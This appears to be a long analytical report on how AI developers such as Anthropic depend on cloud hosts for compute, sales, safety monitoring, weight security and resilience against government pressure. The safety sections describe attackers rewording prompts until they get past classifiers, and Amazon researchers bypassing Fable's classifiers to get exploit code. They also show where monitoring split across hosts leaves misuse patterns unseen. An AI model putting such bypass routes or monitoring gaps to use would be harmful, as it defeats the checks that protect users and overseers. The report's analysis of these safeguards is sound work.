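Spare machines are useful only if the developer's software runs on them. Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPU, and chips from Nvidia and AMD. According to a transcript published by Willison, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown told prospective shareholders that adapting Claude to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. He said that this year Anthropic's Mythos model got Claude running on AMD chips in three days with almost no human help.

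If other developers can do the same, the cost of rewriting software gives hosts much less hold-up power than it did when OpenAI moved to Azure. Brown made his claim in a video meant to sell shares, and getting a model to run is easier than getting it to run cheaply on hundreds of thousands of chips. Even so, the difficulty of moving software is probably falling faster than the difficulty of finding chips.

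Developers also depend less on a single seller for chips than they did. Anthropic has arranged to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, for an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. Zinner describes Google as only one of the providers. If so, software written for TPUs would run on some machines outside Google Cloud.

Trainium, by contrast, is becoming more specialised for Claude, because Anthropic helps Amazon design it. The two companies' engineers talk almost daily, according to Futurum Group's *Is Anthropic’s $100 Billion Pact for AWS Silicon a Bargain*. The better Trainium suits Claude, the more Anthropic would lose by moving to an ordinary chip. Amazon's investment is specialised too, since a chip that suits Claude may suit other customers less well.

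Training is the hardest work to move, and it is also a large part of Anthropic's computing costs. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with less than a third spent on serving customers. That total is lower than the $9.7 billion Kahn gave for research computing alone, so Kahn's figure probably includes research costs other than computing.

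Spare machines also have to be close together to be useful for training. Suppose a training run uses 20 points of Anthropic's capacity at one Amazon site. If Amazon withdraws that capacity and Google can offer 4 points at each of five sites, the formula gives *r* = 20 and a loss of zero, but the run can't restart. Google has trained a Gemini model across several data centres, but it owned all of them and the network between them.

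Anthropic could clear a large Google cluster by stopping whatever was running there. This would be expensive, but a developer with only one host wouldn't have that option. A second cloud therefore protects training best when that cloud already has a site big enough for the developer's largest run.

### Selling on several clouds is different from computing on several

Anthropic's description of Claude as available on all three big clouds is mainly about sales. Its deal with Google also gives it computing power, with access to as many as a million TPUs, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic’s Multi-Cloud AI Factory*. Only the TPUs would give Anthropic somewhere to train if Amazon withdrew.

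If a developer sold its models through three clouds but trained them on one, and the training host withheld the machines needed to train the next model, all three clouds would keep selling the old model. OpenAI had the opposite arrangement for 15 months. It could rent machines from other companies but couldn't sell its API through their clouds.

Managed platforms blur the distinction slightly, because the host supplies its own machines. Anthropic's April agreement with Amazon included extra capacity for Claude on Bedrock. Those machines help serve Claude's customers, but AWS operates the service, so Anthropic can't simply switch them to training when it is short of capacity.

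Selling through several clouds protects a developer against delisting. Suppose a developer earns 20% of its revenue through one host, and that host delists it. If customers who account for half of that revenue buy the same model through another seller, the developer loses 10% of its total revenue instead of 20%. Customers who have committed money to the first cloud may be slower to switch.

Selling a model through several clouds makes a host's threat to delist it less believable, because the host could lose customers to a competitor. If Amazon dropped Claude, a bank that wanted it could buy it from Google and might move other business there too. A host that is the only cloud selling a model doesn't run this risk. But wide distribution doesn't help a developer whose host delays its next training cluster.

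### Debts, shares and competing demands

Using several hosts protects a developer if one drops it, but does less to free it to leave one. If Anthropic moved $3 billion of yearly work from Amazon to Google, and so fell below its minimum spending commitment to Amazon, it would pay Google $3 billion and still owe Amazon the same amount. Paying twice makes it hard for a developer to bargain by threatening to move work it has already promised to a host. It has more freedom with new work, which it can offer to whichever host makes the fewest demands.

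The debts also constrain the hosts. A host that withdrew without good cause would risk breaching the contract, which could release Anthropic from its remaining payments. The minimum Anthropic owes Amazon is about 19% of the roughly $578 billion of business that AWS customers had signed for but not yet received, by Sean's calculation. SemiAnalysis describes Anthropic as the main customer for well over a gigawatt of data centres that AWS was building. Amazon would need another very large customer to fill them, so a threat to end the relationship isn't very credible, although a smaller threat, such as delaying new chips, might be.

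The hosts' shares are mostly non-voting and add little formal control. The agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, though each company can waive its own cap. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust chooses most of the directors, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on other matters.

Money that the hosts have promised but not yet paid gives them more influence. Google agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030, on conditions that include revenue targets for the preceding twelve months. Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches computing capacity targets. Neither condition mentions releases, but a new model is a good way to raise revenue, and Google can postpone payments tied to its revenue targets. A second host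 doesn't remove this pressure, because it attaches its own conditions.

Anthropic can largely ignore this pressure for now. It says it has usually exceeded Google's targets, and it had drawn none of Google's $20 billion by the end of June. It already had ample cash before its share sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A developer with a few months of cash left would have to take such conditions much more seriously.

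A host that sells a developer's models may also be holding some of the developer's money. Anthropic owes Amazon $6.2 billion on older interest-free loans. When the loans fall due, Amazon can choose to withhold payments it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements instead of taking cash. This kind of provision is ordinary in finance, and $6.2 billion is a small sum for Anthropic today. But no agreement with Google or Microsoft would stop Amazon from withholding the payments.

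Adding hosts can delay a launch. If each host had a strict parity clause, the developer would have to wait until all of them were ready. If each were independently ready on time for 80% of launches, three hosts would all be ready for about 51% of launches, compared with 64% for two hosts. Anthropic isn't known to have signed such clauses.

Competing demands can help a developer too. Amazon and Google can't both get a model first, so Anthropic can refuse each by pointing to the other, and offering every host the same date is easy to defend. A developer with one host can't make this argument. There is no public case of Anthropic refusing a host's demand because it had other hosts, so the strength of this position can only be inferred.

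Using several hosts also offers little protection against a threat that affects all of them at once, such as a general shortage of chips or a government order to every large cloud company.

### Would owning data centres be better?

Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence on competitors through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Other companies find the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment for its own use. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Anthropic secures space early but waits to commit to chips until its needs are clearer, which avoids some of the risk of a long minimum commitment.

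If Direct supplied 30% of Anthropic's capacity and the three clouds kept their proportions of the rest, Google's share would fall from 44% to about 31%, Amazon's from 40% to 28%, and Microsoft's from 16% to 11%. With *r* at 5, Anthropic would lose 26 points if it lost Google, 23 if it lost Amazon, and 6 if it lost Microsoft. All three losses are smaller than they would be without Direct, and Anthropic would decide which model ran on the new machines.

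It would still depend on other companies. A landlord could fail to deliver power, and a chip supplier could send its next batch to another customer. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of rent. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during a "Breach Period". At 9%, interest on the full $42 billion would add about $3.8 billion to the debt in the first year.

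These suppliers probably have less reason than a hyperscaler to interfere with releases. A landlord doesn't usually sell a rival to Claude, and Broadcom wants Anthropic to earn enough to repay the notes. In Hart's terms, Anthropic gains residual control over the machines' daily use, but as a tenant it has less control than a company that owns everything. Google and Meta, which own most of their machines, are in a stronger position, as long as they can buy enough chips and electricity.

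A developer that owns or leases its own sites must keep making payments on them even when it has nothing to release. It can't hand an unwanted building back to a cloud company, so it may have to meet a lender's demands instead of a host's.

### The EU's limits on switching charges

The European Union's Data Act tries to reduce dependence on cloud hosts by making them easier to leave. Its cloud rules have applied since September 2025. A host's contract can require at most two months' notice from a customer that wants to switch, and the host must then normally help complete the move within 30 days. If that isn't technically feasible, the host can take up to seven months. Until 12 January 2027, hosts can charge no more than the switch costs them. From that date, they can't charge for switching at all, including egress fees.

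These fees are tiny for a frontier developer. At an assumed price of five cents a gigabyte, moving the 800-gigabyte weights file from the earlier examples would cost $40. Moving ten petabytes (ten million gigabytes) of training data would cost $500,000, which is less than 0.0005% of Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon.

The Act does much less about the larger costs. It doesn't count penalties for ending a contract early as switching charges, so a host may still be able to collect on a minimum commitment. The ban on switching charges also exempts services that a host has mostly built for one customer and doesn't sell from its general catalogue. This exemption could cover a training cluster designed for a single developer. A developer that uses two clouds side by side may still have to pay the cost of moving data between them.

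The switching rules cover services to customers in the EU, so they may not apply to a contract between Anthropic in San Francisco and AWS in Seattle. They could help a small European developer that rents ordinary machines on standard terms, because a $500,000 bill and a long notice period might be enough to keep it from leaving. But no switching rule requires the next host to have chips available.

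## How does running on several clouds affect safety controls?

A developer that adds a cloud also adds a company that may store users' prompts, look for misuse and decide whom to cut off. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, through its own Claude Platform and through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. The same safety policy applies to the model everywhere, but different companies carry it out.

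### One model on four platforms

Some of Fable's safeguards are *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers as they pass and block those that look dangerous. Other software searches stored prompts and answers for patterns that no single request would reveal. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords a prompt, perhaps hundreds of times, until one version gets past the safeguards. Somebody has to keep the text long enough to find such patterns, and Anthropic set the period at 30 days.

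The table shows the default arrangements in late 2026. Some entries in the last two rows are inferences from who runs each service and from the hosts' standard terms.

| | Claude Platform | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud (Google-run version) | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | Anthropic | AWS | Google | Anthropic, on Azure |
| Who searches stored text for misuse | Anthropic | AWS | Unclear; the text stays on Google Cloud | Anthropic |
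| Who may read flagged text | A few approved Anthropic reviewers | AWS staff | Unclear | Anthropic reviewers |
| How long the text is kept | At least 30 days | Up to 30 days | 30 days | At least 30 days |
| Who can ban a customer | Anthropic | AWS | Google | Anthropic; Microsoft can suspend the Azure account |
| Who can withdraw the model | Anthropic | AWS, if necessary at Anthropic's request | Google, if necessary at Anthropic's request | Anthropic or Microsoft |

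Bedrock differs most from Anthropic's own service. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS stores all Fable traffic, that its staff may read what the classifiers flag, and that it doesn't share the text with the developer. AWS can suspend a customer from one model or from all of Bedrock. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that Anthropic's enforcement systems apply to "all traffic". Both statements could be true if Anthropic's software runs on AWS's machines and only AWS sees the results.

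The storage periods don't quite match either. Anthropic requires at least 30 days and AWS promises at most 30, so AWS can satisfy both only by keeping everything for exactly 30 days. The mismatch is probably just imprecise drafting.

A customer can also use Fable from an AWS account through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic keeps the text as it does on its own service. Two teams at the same bank could therefore use the same model and pay the same cloud company, but AWS would monitor one team and Anthropic the other.

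Claude on Foundry is closer to resale than to a managed platform. According to Microsoft, Anthropic runs the model on Azure and is the *data processor*, the company that handles the text on the customer's behalf. InfoQ (2026) reported that text flagged by the safeguards can leave Azure for review by Anthropic, even when the customer has chosen the Azure-hosted version. InfoQ also quoted an anonymous Reddit user whose client, a big Dutch bank, doesn't allow Claude through Foundry because of how it handles data.

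A blocked request can have different results depending on where the model is hosted. Anthropic sends requests that Fable's classifiers block to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. On Bedrock, the customer's software receives a refusal message and must handle it, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. The cybersecurity and biology classifiers operate in both places. Part of the difference in how blocked requests are handled may be between apps and APIs rather than between companies.

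Because monitoring is split between companies, AWS can see a pattern of misuse on Bedrock and Anthropic can see one on its own service, but neither company necessarily sees a pattern that covers both. Bans have the same limit, since each company bans only its own customers.

Anthropic had to withdraw Fable from every platform on 12 June, three days after launch, to comply with US export controls. It could stop its own service directly, but on Bedrock it asked AWS to revoke access, which AWS announced the same day. AWS cooperated, so the case doesn't show what a developer could do if a host refused.

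Fable's return was more uneven. Anthropic restored it on its own services on 1 July and promised to re-enable it on the three clouds "as quickly as possible", according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A developer that sells through managed platforms can decide that a model is safe to offer again, but it needs each host's help to restore the model on that host's platform.

### The dispute over Fable's stored data

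To use Fable at launch, Bedrock customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could ask staff to review them. With every earlier model on Bedrock, this text had stayed within AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*. Many companies had approved Bedrock for confidential work because of that guarantee.

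Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued in Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* that AWS had given up its neutrality between customers and developers to avoid looking left behind. The change also created practical problems. A hospital might have a contract that let AWS handle patients' records but none with Anthropic. AWS gave security teams no advance notice, and the setting that let customers send data to Anthropic went live in the same minute as the model.

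In this case, Anthropic set the condition and AWS accepted it, even though it damaged one of Bedrock's main selling points. In the bargaining model, AWS would have lost a lot by refusing, because its customers could have bought Fable from Google, Microsoft or Anthropic itself. Selling through several clouds probably strengthened Anthropic's bargaining position, though Anthropic might have insisted on the condition even with a single host.

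By October, AWS had replaced the arrangement with one in which AWS holds the text and its own staff do any human review. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a customer chooses a setting, from storing nothing up to allowing human review by AWS, and Bedrock refuses any request to Fable if the setting is too low. Anthropic still requires the review as a condition of access and still decides which customers can use Claude without any storage.

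The new arrangement restores most of Bedrock's old guarantee, but it gives Anthropic less information about how people misuse its model. It also leaves the review to AWS, which earns money from the customers it reviews and sells competing models. However, AWS can compare a customer's use of Fable with other signs of trouble in the same account that Anthropic might not see, such as stolen passwords.

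In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) described a further change, a system that stores the text in the customer's cloud account under encryption keys the customer can control. Anthropic's software searches the text for signs of serious misuse and sends warnings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic said it would offer equivalent controls on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, and that it had developed them with more than 100 customers.

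Warning the customer should work well against a thief using a company's stolen login, since the company wants to catch the thief. It is a weaker check when the company itself is misusing the model, because the warning goes to the people responsible. Anthropic's classifiers still block dangerous requests as they arrive, so the customer doesn't control every safeguard.

*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Eligible Bedrock customers can use Fable with no storage until 31 December. Anthropic had argued that the 30-day retention rule was needed because checking requests one at a time isn't enough, so the Bedrock exemption temporarily allows some of the risk that the rule was meant to reduce.

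Anthropic had commercial reasons to compromise. It predicted in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular with customers who were used to having no data stored, and many businesses did decline to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models' reasoning, wouldn't run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic discussed the storage problem in its S-1, and Mowshowitz lists it among the causes of a difficult third quarter, along with unpopular Opus models and strong competition from GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has published an estimate of how much each cause cost.

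### OpenAI's cyber models on Bedrock

OpenAI restricts who can use its cybersecurity models. Its cyber-defence programme, Daybreak, has two access levels. Blue offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Red offers models trained specifically for security research. In August, OpenAI announced that both levels were available on Amazon Bedrock (*Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026). On 1 December, GPT-6 Cyber joined Red, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna joined Blue.

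Attackers can do real damage with the Red models, which help users find weaknesses in software and reproduce attacks on them. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of these skills, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to oaoage's *GPT-6 Cyber・Sol・Luna が Amazon Bedrock に* (2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase is using OpenAI's cyber models on Bedrock to test its defences.

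A customer needs approval from both OpenAI and AWS to use GPT-5.6 Cyber through AWS. AWS's *Daybreak Red* sets out the procedure, in which the customer enrols with OpenAI and then asks AWS for access. The same procedure applies to the December models. Either company can therefore keep out a customer that the other is willing to serve.

Two approvals are much safer than one only if the companies check different things. Suppose each company would turn away 90% of unsuitable applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of unsuitable applicants get past both. If AWS relies on OpenAI's decision, 10% do. Suitable applicants also have two chances to be rejected. If each company independently approves 90% of them, 19% are denied access.

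AWS does most of the monitoring after a customer is approved. According to AWS (2026), it keeps traffic flagged by the classifiers for up to 30 days and checks it with software. Customers don't have to share their data with OpenAI, and they can ask AWS to store nothing. OpenAI therefore knows who has access but may have to rely on AWS to learn how they use it. The published terms don't specify when AWS would tell OpenAI that an approved customer was attacking someone.

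AWS stores all traffic for Anthropic's general-purpose model, Fable, but only flagged traffic for OpenAI's security research model. Because AWS hosts both, the difference must come largely from the developers. OpenAI relies more on choosing its customers, while Anthropic offers Fable to almost anyone and looks for misuse afterwards. Storing only flagged traffic would miss an attack in which every request looked harmless, although a vetted security team is less likely to attempt one.

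OpenAI is also trying to expand the group of approved customers. It is offering up to $25 million in AWS credits for the Daybreak models, at $50,000 for each eligible customer in essential services, which is enough for 500 customers. As the companies approve more customers, the safety of these models depends more on AWS's monitoring and less on OpenAI's vetting.

### Three faults in Claude, 2025

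The safeguards above rely on customers getting the same model on every platform, which didn't always happen in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes three overlapping faults that made some of Claude's answers worse.

One fault sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long documents. It began on 5 August, and a routine change on 29 August made it much worse. The other two faults affected how Claude chose its next word on Google's TPU chips. One of them sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

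| Fault | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 0.18% at the peak | Under 0.0004% |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4; share not published | None | None |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; share not published | None | None |

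At its worst rates, the first fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service, 0.18% on Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud. These percentages understate how many people noticed. Once a user's request went to the wrong server, that user's later requests tended to go there too, and about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

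The compiler fault shows why identical weights can give different answers. A *compiler* translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next word, and Anthropic's program stored these probabilities as 16-bit numbers. The TPU's compiler converted some calculations to more precise 32-bit numbers to make them faster. For example, probabilities of 0.4510 and 0.4505 both round to 0.4512 in this 16-bit format, so the two words look tied, while a 32-bit calculation still ranks one higher.

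Different parts of Anthropic's program could therefore calculate different words as the most likely, and the program sometimes dropped the most likely word. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024, then removed it when it rewrote the program in August 2025. This exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. The shortcut failed only with certain models and numbers of simultaneous requests, and turning on debugging tools could change whether it failed. Anthropic eventually replaced it with an exact method.

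Anthropic runs Claude on several makes of chip and tries to give users the same quality on all of them. Each new make adds another version of the software to check. Anthropic has reported faults that made Claude's answers worse, which its usual checks, including safety evaluations, missed. It did not report any failed safeguards, but a similar fault could affect a classifier or make a model less likely to refuse a dangerous request. A safety test on one company's chips is therefore good evidence, but not proof, of how the same model will behave on another's.

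The faults were nevertheless worst on Anthropic's own service, and the only two that involved word choice occurred there. Separate systems contained the damage, since customers on other clouds mostly had a working model throughout, but also slowed the repair. By 16 September, Anthropic had fixed the first fault on its own service and on Google Cloud, but the Bedrock fix was still in progress.

Anthropic's privacy rules made the faults harder to find because they limit when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those not sent in as feedback. Engineers trying to reproduce a bad answer often couldn't see the prompt that had caused it. The reports were also confusing because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic promised more tests on the live service and better tools for investigating complaints while protecting users' privacy.

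Bedrock's current terms for Fable would make a similar investigation harder in one respect. AWS stores the text and doesn't share it with Anthropic, so Anthropic's engineers would need help from AWS or a customer to examine a bad answer there.

### Which hosts' staff could reach the weights?

Each host that runs a model needs a copy of its weights on its machines, which gives thieves another place to try and more staff to bribe or deceive. Suppose the chance of a theft in a given year is p at each of n hosts, and that thefts at different hosts are unrelated. Then:

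**chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each host has a 1% chance of a theft, the chance of at least one theft rises from 1% with one host to 3.9% with four. But if each host also has a 1% chance of being out of service on a given day, the chance of a complete outage that day falls from 1 in 100 with one host to 1 in 100 million with four, assuming outages are independent. The real benefit is smaller, because hosts share suppliers and a developer can send the same faulty software to all of them, but extra hosts still make a complete outage less likely.

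Theft of a model's weights is more serious than an outage, which is temporary, because the developer can't get the weights back and the thief can remove the safeguards. A developer could therefore reasonably sell its ordinary models on every cloud and keep its most dangerous ones with one or two hosts. OpenAI has decided that the extra exposure is acceptable for GPT-6 Cyber, at least on Bedrock.

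Anthropic's 2025 security standard for its most capable models, ASL-3, aimed to stop criminal groups and corporate espionage teams from stealing weights. In May of that year, Anthropic excluded *sophisticated insiders* from the standard's scope. The term roughly means people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. It is unclear whether the exclusion covers an engineer at Amazon or Google, who works for another company but may have deep access to the machines.

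Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably breaking its own standard, which covered corporate espionage, because a determined team inside one of its cloud hosts could probably take the model weights. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief security officer, replied that the company applied the ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions for them, but that he couldn't discuss particular partnerships.

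Clinton answered the charge that Anthropic treated its cloud hosts more leniently, but outsiders still can't judge whether the protections would stop a host's own engineers from stealing model weights. Habryka didn't show that anyone had stolen weights or tried to. They disagree mainly about how much to rely on unproven protections, and Anthropic can't publish the details without helping thieves.

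Hosts have built their own protections. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS says it launched Mantle, Bedrock's newer inference system, in 2025 with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights". It also describes Bedrock as a *zero operator access* service, meaning that AWS staff shouldn't be able to read customers' text in ordinary operation. The human review of Fable traffic is an exception to this. Confidential computing could protect the weights further, though the developer would still have to trust the chip maker.

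### What could hosts report to each other or to a regulator?

Hosts already exchange some safety findings with developers. Amazon's researchers got past Fable's classifiers and had the model identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, write exploit code. Anthropic then found that much weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops harmless programming requests more often.

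Running a model on several clouds has the advantage that each host has security staff who can test it. But Amazon, one such host, also sells competing models, so an alarming report could help its business even if its researchers were acting in good faith. A shared way to judge the severity of reported problems would make such reports harder to exaggerate or dismiss.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a proposal for scoring jailbreaks. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. The Amazon technique would score low on added ability. The proposal doesn't require hosts to share customers' prompts.

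No similar arrangement exists for adding up the computing a customer uses on different clouds. Suppose a developer performs 10²⁶ operations, divided in the same proportions as Anthropic's minimum commitments to its three largest cloud hosts. Google would count 4.4 × 10²⁵, Amazon 4.0 × 10²⁵ and Microsoft 1.6 × 10²⁵. No host would know the total, even if all three counts were accurate.

This is why Heim and colleagues wanted hosts to keep records under common rules and report their largest customers' use to a government, which could then combine the figures. A regulator that relied on one host might think a developer was less than half its real size. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, would have covered only foreign customers.

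To combine the figures, hosts would have to count 8-bit and 16-bit operations in the same way and avoid counting rented machines twice. SpaceX rents chips to Google, for example, so both companies might report the same work.

Developers could object that the reports would reveal their business plans. A sudden rise in computing use might show competitors that a large model was in training, and a leak from a central database would expose every developer's data at once. The objection is weaker for annual totals than for daily ones. Some of the information is already public, because Anthropic has told investors how much it spends on computing and how much it has promised to each large host.

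The effect on competition is a more serious problem if hosts report to each other. Amazon could learn how much work a customer was giving to Google and use this to set its prices or time its offers. It could also learn more about developers whose models compete with its own. Regulators normally discourage competitors from exchanging information like this. Hosts could avoid most of this problem by reporting only to a regulator that kept each host's figures from the others.

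A regulator could also ask developers for their totals and use the hosts' records to check them. OpenAI and Anthropic know what they run on every cloud and can separate one training run from another, which a host often can't. This would require less information from hosts, and a regulator would need to investigate only when the figures disagreed.

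## Can a government stop a model by pressing its hosts?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX compete with each other, but all four are American companies that sell to the US military. A developer that spreads its work across them can keep operating after a dispute with one. It has much less protection against the US government, which can give all four the same order or threaten them with the loss of federal contracts.

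Anthropic had two disputes with the government in 2026. In February, the defence secretary announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company, a ban that would have covered its hosts. The hosts kept selling Claude to everyone except the military. In June, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic withdrew them the same day, without any known government order to a host.

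### The disagreement over military uses

The military used Claude through other companies' platforms. From March 2025 it had its own version, Claude Gov, under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic had far less control over Claude here than on its own service, because it couldn't see the military's prompts, change a model after delivering it, or shut it down. Cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each new model before the military used it.

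In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, one on autonomous weapons and one on surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

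On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a *supply-chain risk*, meaning a supplier that might sabotage or interfere with government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused on 26 February.

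| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth bans military contractors from dealing with the company |
| 3–5 March | The Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk and orders its products removed within 180 days |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocks the February orders and one of the two designations |
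| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

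### What officials told contractors

Hegseth announced on X that companies doing business with the military could no longer conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately. Read literally, this barred Amazon from renting chips to Anthropic or selling Claude to a bank unless it gave up its military work. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, which would have been difficult if the companies that delivered Claude to the Pentagon had to stop dealing with Anthropic.

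The formal letter, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was much narrower. It excluded Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems. A memo the next day told the Pentagon's departments to remove Claude within 180 days (by 1 September) and applied the ban to contractors' work for the Pentagon. Contractors would have to certify that they didn't use Claude in that work, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic as supply-chain risk*.

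The broader version had already alarmed Anthropic's customers, and more than 100 businesses had contacted the company. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. The law firm Willkie warned in *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a threat to designate other companies that kept dealing with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the government.

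Officials might not need a formal ban to carry out such a threat. Judge Lin pointed out that the Pentagon has broad freedom to choose its contractors, so it could quietly stop giving new work to companies that ignored Hegseth's post. A host that lost a contract this way would struggle to prove the reason. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported the ban on all business with Anthropic, but by late August Hegseth still hadn't withdrawn it.

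### How Amazon, Google and Microsoft responded

Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Claude could stay available through Microsoft's office software, GitHub and Foundry to every customer except the Pentagon. Google and Amazon said much the same, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. AWS added that it was helping military customers move from Claude to other models on AWS.

All three large clouds that sold Anthropic's models applied the same ban, so a military customer couldn't avoid it by changing clouds, and selling through several hosts didn't protect Anthropic in this part of the market. But the hosts had little to lose by complying. AWS could keep the military as a customer by selling it a different model, while Anthropic lost the business.

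Roytburg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that the Pentagon had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models by mid-June. The Pentagon also promised to stop relying on a single AI supplier, just as developers had already learned not to rely on a single cloud.

Complying with the broader ban would have cost the hosts much more. If a host earns 5 from military contracts and 11 from a developer, it would rather lose the military contracts. But if the government can also threaten civilian federal work worth 10, the host would do better to drop the developer. Anthropic has since promised Amazon an average of at least $11.0 billion a year, so a threat to Amazon would now have to be very large to work.

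The hosts' response in March is only weak evidence that they would resist government pressure. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the scope of the designation was still unclear, but Microsoft made its statement the day after Anthropic received the narrower letter. The hosts could believe, and tell the Pentagon, that they were obeying the letter. None had to choose publicly between Anthropic and the military.

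### Conflicting rulings under two laws

The Pentagon used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Lin considered a procurement law that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that the law covered secret attacks and did not apply to a company that openly insisted on contract terms. She also found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond first.

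The Pentagon had justified the designation in a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The Pentagon dropped this argument once it was clear that Anthropic lacked the access to do so, and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future model. But the Pentagon and its contractors test new models before using them. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin ruled that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but couldn't impose these wider penalties.

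The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, considered a broader 2018 law and in April refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed interference in the military's choice of AI during a war against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

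In September, two of the three judges upheld the designation. They held that the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In their view, the law applies to a supplier's actions, whatever its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" isn't the kind of risk the law covers.

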